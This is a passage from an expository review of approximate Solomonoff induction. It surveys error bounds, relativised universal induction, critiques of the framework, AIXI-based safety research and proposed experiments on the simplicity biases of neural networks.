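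In a newer approach, the source of programs also learns. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train a generator to write programs and a learner to predict their outputs. They reward the generator for programs at the edge of the learner's ability, measured by how well the learner's weight changes on a program's output align with the recent direction of its learning. Although the learner trained on no natural data, its loss on such data fell predictably as computation increased. It could also learn new tasks from examples in its input, with its weights fixed. But because the generator keeps changing the mix of programs, the learner no longer approximates one fixed mixture, and the argument about log loss does not establish what it converges to.

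### What a small excess loss guarantees

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives if a network's excess loss is at most $\eta$ bits. They measure error by squaring the difference between predicted and true probabilities and adding up the results over all symbols and all time. An even-odds guess about a bit that is certain contributes one half. For a source with weight $w$ in the mixture, the total expected error is at most about

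$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is the familiar one, which for universal weights is about the source's complexity. The second is the effect of approximation, and it grows exponentially with complexity. With an excess loss of a thousandth of a bit per sequence, the bounds are:

| Weight of the source | Exact mixture | Approximate mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 7 | 12 |
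| $2^{-20}$ | 14 | 1,200 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 21 | 1,200,000 |

The growth is real, not a weakness of the proof. Suppose an opening string has probability $2^{-30}$ under the mixture, and a network predicts perfectly except that it gives even odds for each of the million symbols after that string. This adds less than a thousandth of a bit to its average loss. But the network makes all million bad predictions on a source that always begins with the string. Li and Teng prove that, for any fixed excess loss, infinitely many computable sources allow errors of this order.

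If we instead average over sources with the weights used in training, approximation adds at most $0.7\,\eta$ to the error. The sources on which the network fails are rare, so they have little weight in this average. A network can therefore score well across a broad set of tasks and still fail badly on an unusual one.

Between these extremes, if the test conditions give no source more than $C$ times its training weight, the added error is of order $\log_2C+C\eta$. A change of reference machine is one such shift. If each of two machines can imitate the other with a 10-bit prefix, $C$ may be about a million. With the same excess loss as before, the bound on the added error is then about 940, whereas for the exact predictor the same change adds at most 10 bits to the regret bound. The result is also a reason to add data from important but rare kinds of task, because the guarantee then depends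 on their new share of the training data.

An agent can increase the approximation error because it chooses which situations it enters. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that training does not constrain a model's predictions for actions absent from the data, and that a planner tends to choose branches where its model is too optimistic. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the agent reaches some situation more often than the training data did. The error from approximation can then be of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, so the effects of a rare task and a rare action can multiply.

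For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's estimated value is at most the probability of entering a poorly covered branch, plus a term that shrinks with $\eta$. If a branch counts as poorly covered when the agent reaches it more than ten times as often as the training data did, an excess loss of 0.001 makes the second term about 0.06. Suwandi also notes that earlier arguments for seeing transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction do not show that any predictor in actual use has a small excess loss.

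### Universal induction relative to what one already knows

These bounds assume a given training mixture. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, examines what could justify choosing one mixture over another. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorems.

Suppose an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These data do not determine its value at 0, because $19^{16}$ functions fit them, and exactly $19^{15}$ of those functions give each of the 19 possible answers. For example, the function $x$ gives 0, while $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, counted modulo 19, gives 9, and both fit the data equally well. A learner that starts with equal weights for all functions therefore learns nothing about inputs it has not seen.

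Learning from earlier problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, so it faces the same difficulty. The paper illustrates this with a population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function and survives a day if its answer is right. If the initial population contains all functions equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so evolution can accumulate useful biases only if the starting population is already biased.

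Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland therefore look for a bias that does not depend on a notion of absolute simplicity. They propose favouring predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from information one already has. A script that downloads a language model is short for someone with internet access, whereas a program containing next year's share prices is not short for anyone today. Formally, they give the universal machine a store $q$ of background information, which its programs can read at any time. Write $M^q$ for the resulting universal distribution, $\mu_p$ for the predictor with program $p$, and $L$ for total log loss. Then for any data $x$,

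$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c,$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can read both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. A universal predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, so it loses at most a constant more than $\mu_p$ does. The fraction compares that predictor with one that cannot read $p$, and its logarithm is the information about the data that $p$ contains and $q$ lacks.

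For example, let the data be 1,000 coin tosses, and let a rival's program contain the first 300 of them plus a million unrelated random bits. The older bound depends on the program's length, so it allows a regret of more than a million bits. The new bound allows about 300 bits. Another theorem in the paper limits what a clever designer can achieve. If a method takes $r$ bits to describe, given $q$, the predictors it produces contain, on average, at most about $r$ bits of new information about the data, even if the method uses random numbers.

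The bound applies only to log loss. If a predictor must guess each bit instead of giving probabilities, an adversary can make every guess wrong. One of two constant predictors, always 0 or always 1, is still right at least half the time, so the regret is large even against a predictor that contains no information about the data.

The prediction also depends on whether past observations are treated as background or as earlier data. If a long run of zeros is treated as earlier data, the probability of a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the same zeros are only background to a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed level, because the predictor must now perform comparably to predictors that only have to predict the new sequence.

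Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue that current AI systems roughly approximate $M^q$, but describe the evidence as preliminary. Much of it concerns which functions networks tend to compute. Wide networks have disproportionately many weight settings that compute functions a narrower network could also compute, so a random setting that fits the data tends to compute a simple function. A small network can encode a small circuit, which is close to a short program. Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to universal computation. Several studies have also likened language models' learning from examples in their input to Bayesian inference.

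These findings do not fully establish that neural networks approximate universal predictors. A preference for narrow networks might not extend to all short programs, and random weight settings might not resemble those that training produces. Transformers can carry out universal computation, but this does not show that they weight programs by length.

### Whether approximating the ideal means anything

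Sterkenburg doubts that calling a practical predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction is informative. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on running time and program length that reduce Solomonoff induction to exactly that predictor. This is true even of a program that always gives even odds. Machine learning could then be called a path towards Solomonoff induction whatever methods it used.

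Sterkenburg finds the ideal almost empty as practical advice. It gives no basis for choosing which of the infinitely many universal distributions to approximate, or for judging which approximations are better in the short run. Every computable approximation also loses the ideal's universality, so the remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of Solomonoff induction say that approximation deals with uncomputability and that convergence deals with the arbitrary choice of machine. These two defenses may not work together, because two finite approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

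Fixing the machine and the limits first greatly weakens the objection about arbitrary machines. The excess loss $\eta$ is then a definite number, and it is usually large for a predictor that always gives even odds. In the context-tree experiment, researchers could measure $\eta$, and it was close to zero. For random programs, $\eta$ is well defined but would take too much computation to calculate, and for a language model trained on human text, nobody has specified the machine.

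The relativised theory offers a different answer, which is that people with access to a better machine can include an interpreter for it in their background information and then need only a short pointer to use it. This replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a description of what they know, though a reference machine still determines the constant $c$. It does not answer Sterkenburg's point about finite approximations, because $M^q$ is as uncomputable as $M$.

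An argument from online discussion forums goes further. Its premise, which is correct, is that any computable average of programs is itself a single program, which Solomonoff's predictor already includes as one hypothesis among many. Its conclusion is that the theory describes only the advantage that an uncomputable predictor has over all computable ones, which no real system can share. But a computable average can still have useful guarantees relative to its own components. An equal average of a million predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them, and context-tree weighting makes such averaging fast. The argument does show that these guarantees come from the particular set of hypotheses, not from the universality of $M$.

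Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, defined intelligence in 2008 as efficient optimisation across many domains, so achieving the same result with less computation counts as more intelligent. He objects that a theory that grants unlimited computation leaves out the main thing it ought to explain. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that transformers can reproduce $T$ steps of a finite-state machine in a number of layers proportional to $\log T$, but Solomonoff's theory does not count such a shortcut as an advantage. Wyeth similarly doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded rationality.

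Wyeth nevertheless belongs to AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation. In its founding announcement, AIXI Labs argues for studying AIXI because it is general and open to mathematical analysis, whereas most AI methods are either powerful but opaque or open to analysis only in narrow settings. Standard theories of reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which excludes the disasters that a theory of safety should cover. AIXI Labs would prefer to study efficient, provably correct algorithms for general environments that allow such disasters, but it considers requiring worst-case efficiency too strict, because AI has succeeded by learning shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case.

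The organisation also believes that agents that learn continually and plan far ahead approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It concedes that this claim needs more rigour, and one of its open questions is how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity. Wyeth makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. This does not require real systems to resemble AIXI closely.

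One reader of the announcement accepted that a theorist can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but saw little reason to think that current training methods produce one. Reward in AIXI's formula is the quantity to maximise, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, and the reader expected them to keep choosing methods for which the signal works. In a separate discussion of whether such research could speed up AI capabilities, a member of AIXI Labs called language models the best known approximation of AIXI and said the organisation aims to develop a theory of what they do. The member did not measure how far language models are from AIXI, so Sterkenburg's objection still applies.

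### Telling a universal bias from learned structure

Good performance on new data doesn't by itself show why a network generalises. By the No Free Lunch argument, a network that fits every training sequence could still behave in any way on other sequences, even if the training sequences came from random programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland conclude that the training data alone cannot explain the generalisation in Grau-Moya's experiments. They recommend testing untrained networks for a bias towards short programs.

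In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues drew random weights for a neural network and recorded which functions resulted. A function's frequency fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as measured by Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but objects to treating this measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The result shows a particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which data that bias suits.

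A sharper test would use functions on which the two measures disagree. The binary digits of π have a short program, but a search for repeated patterns finds none. If random networks produced such strings much more often than they produced typical random strings of the same length, that would be evidence of a preference for short programs. If they produced both equally rarely, a preference for repetition would be enough to explain the results so far. The strings would also have to be quick to compute, so that the networks could represent them.

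One could train two networks of the same design, one on the outputs of random programs and the other on equally compressible data whose only patterns are repetition and local frequencies. If the first then did better on programs written in an unrelated language, it would have learned something about computation in general. Bloem's comparison with simple counting models is a step toward this test.

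The predictions of different network architectures should also converge if the networks approximate the same mixture. In Grau-Moya's experiments, transformers and LSTMs trained on random programs transferred best to different kinds of data, so part of what they transferred must have come from their architectures. The failure of transformers on longer sequences is harder to interpret, because the mixture in that experiment covered only sequences of up to 256 symbols. Still, a network that had found the program behind a sequence should be able to continue it past symbol 256, unlike one that had learned patterns tied to particular positions.
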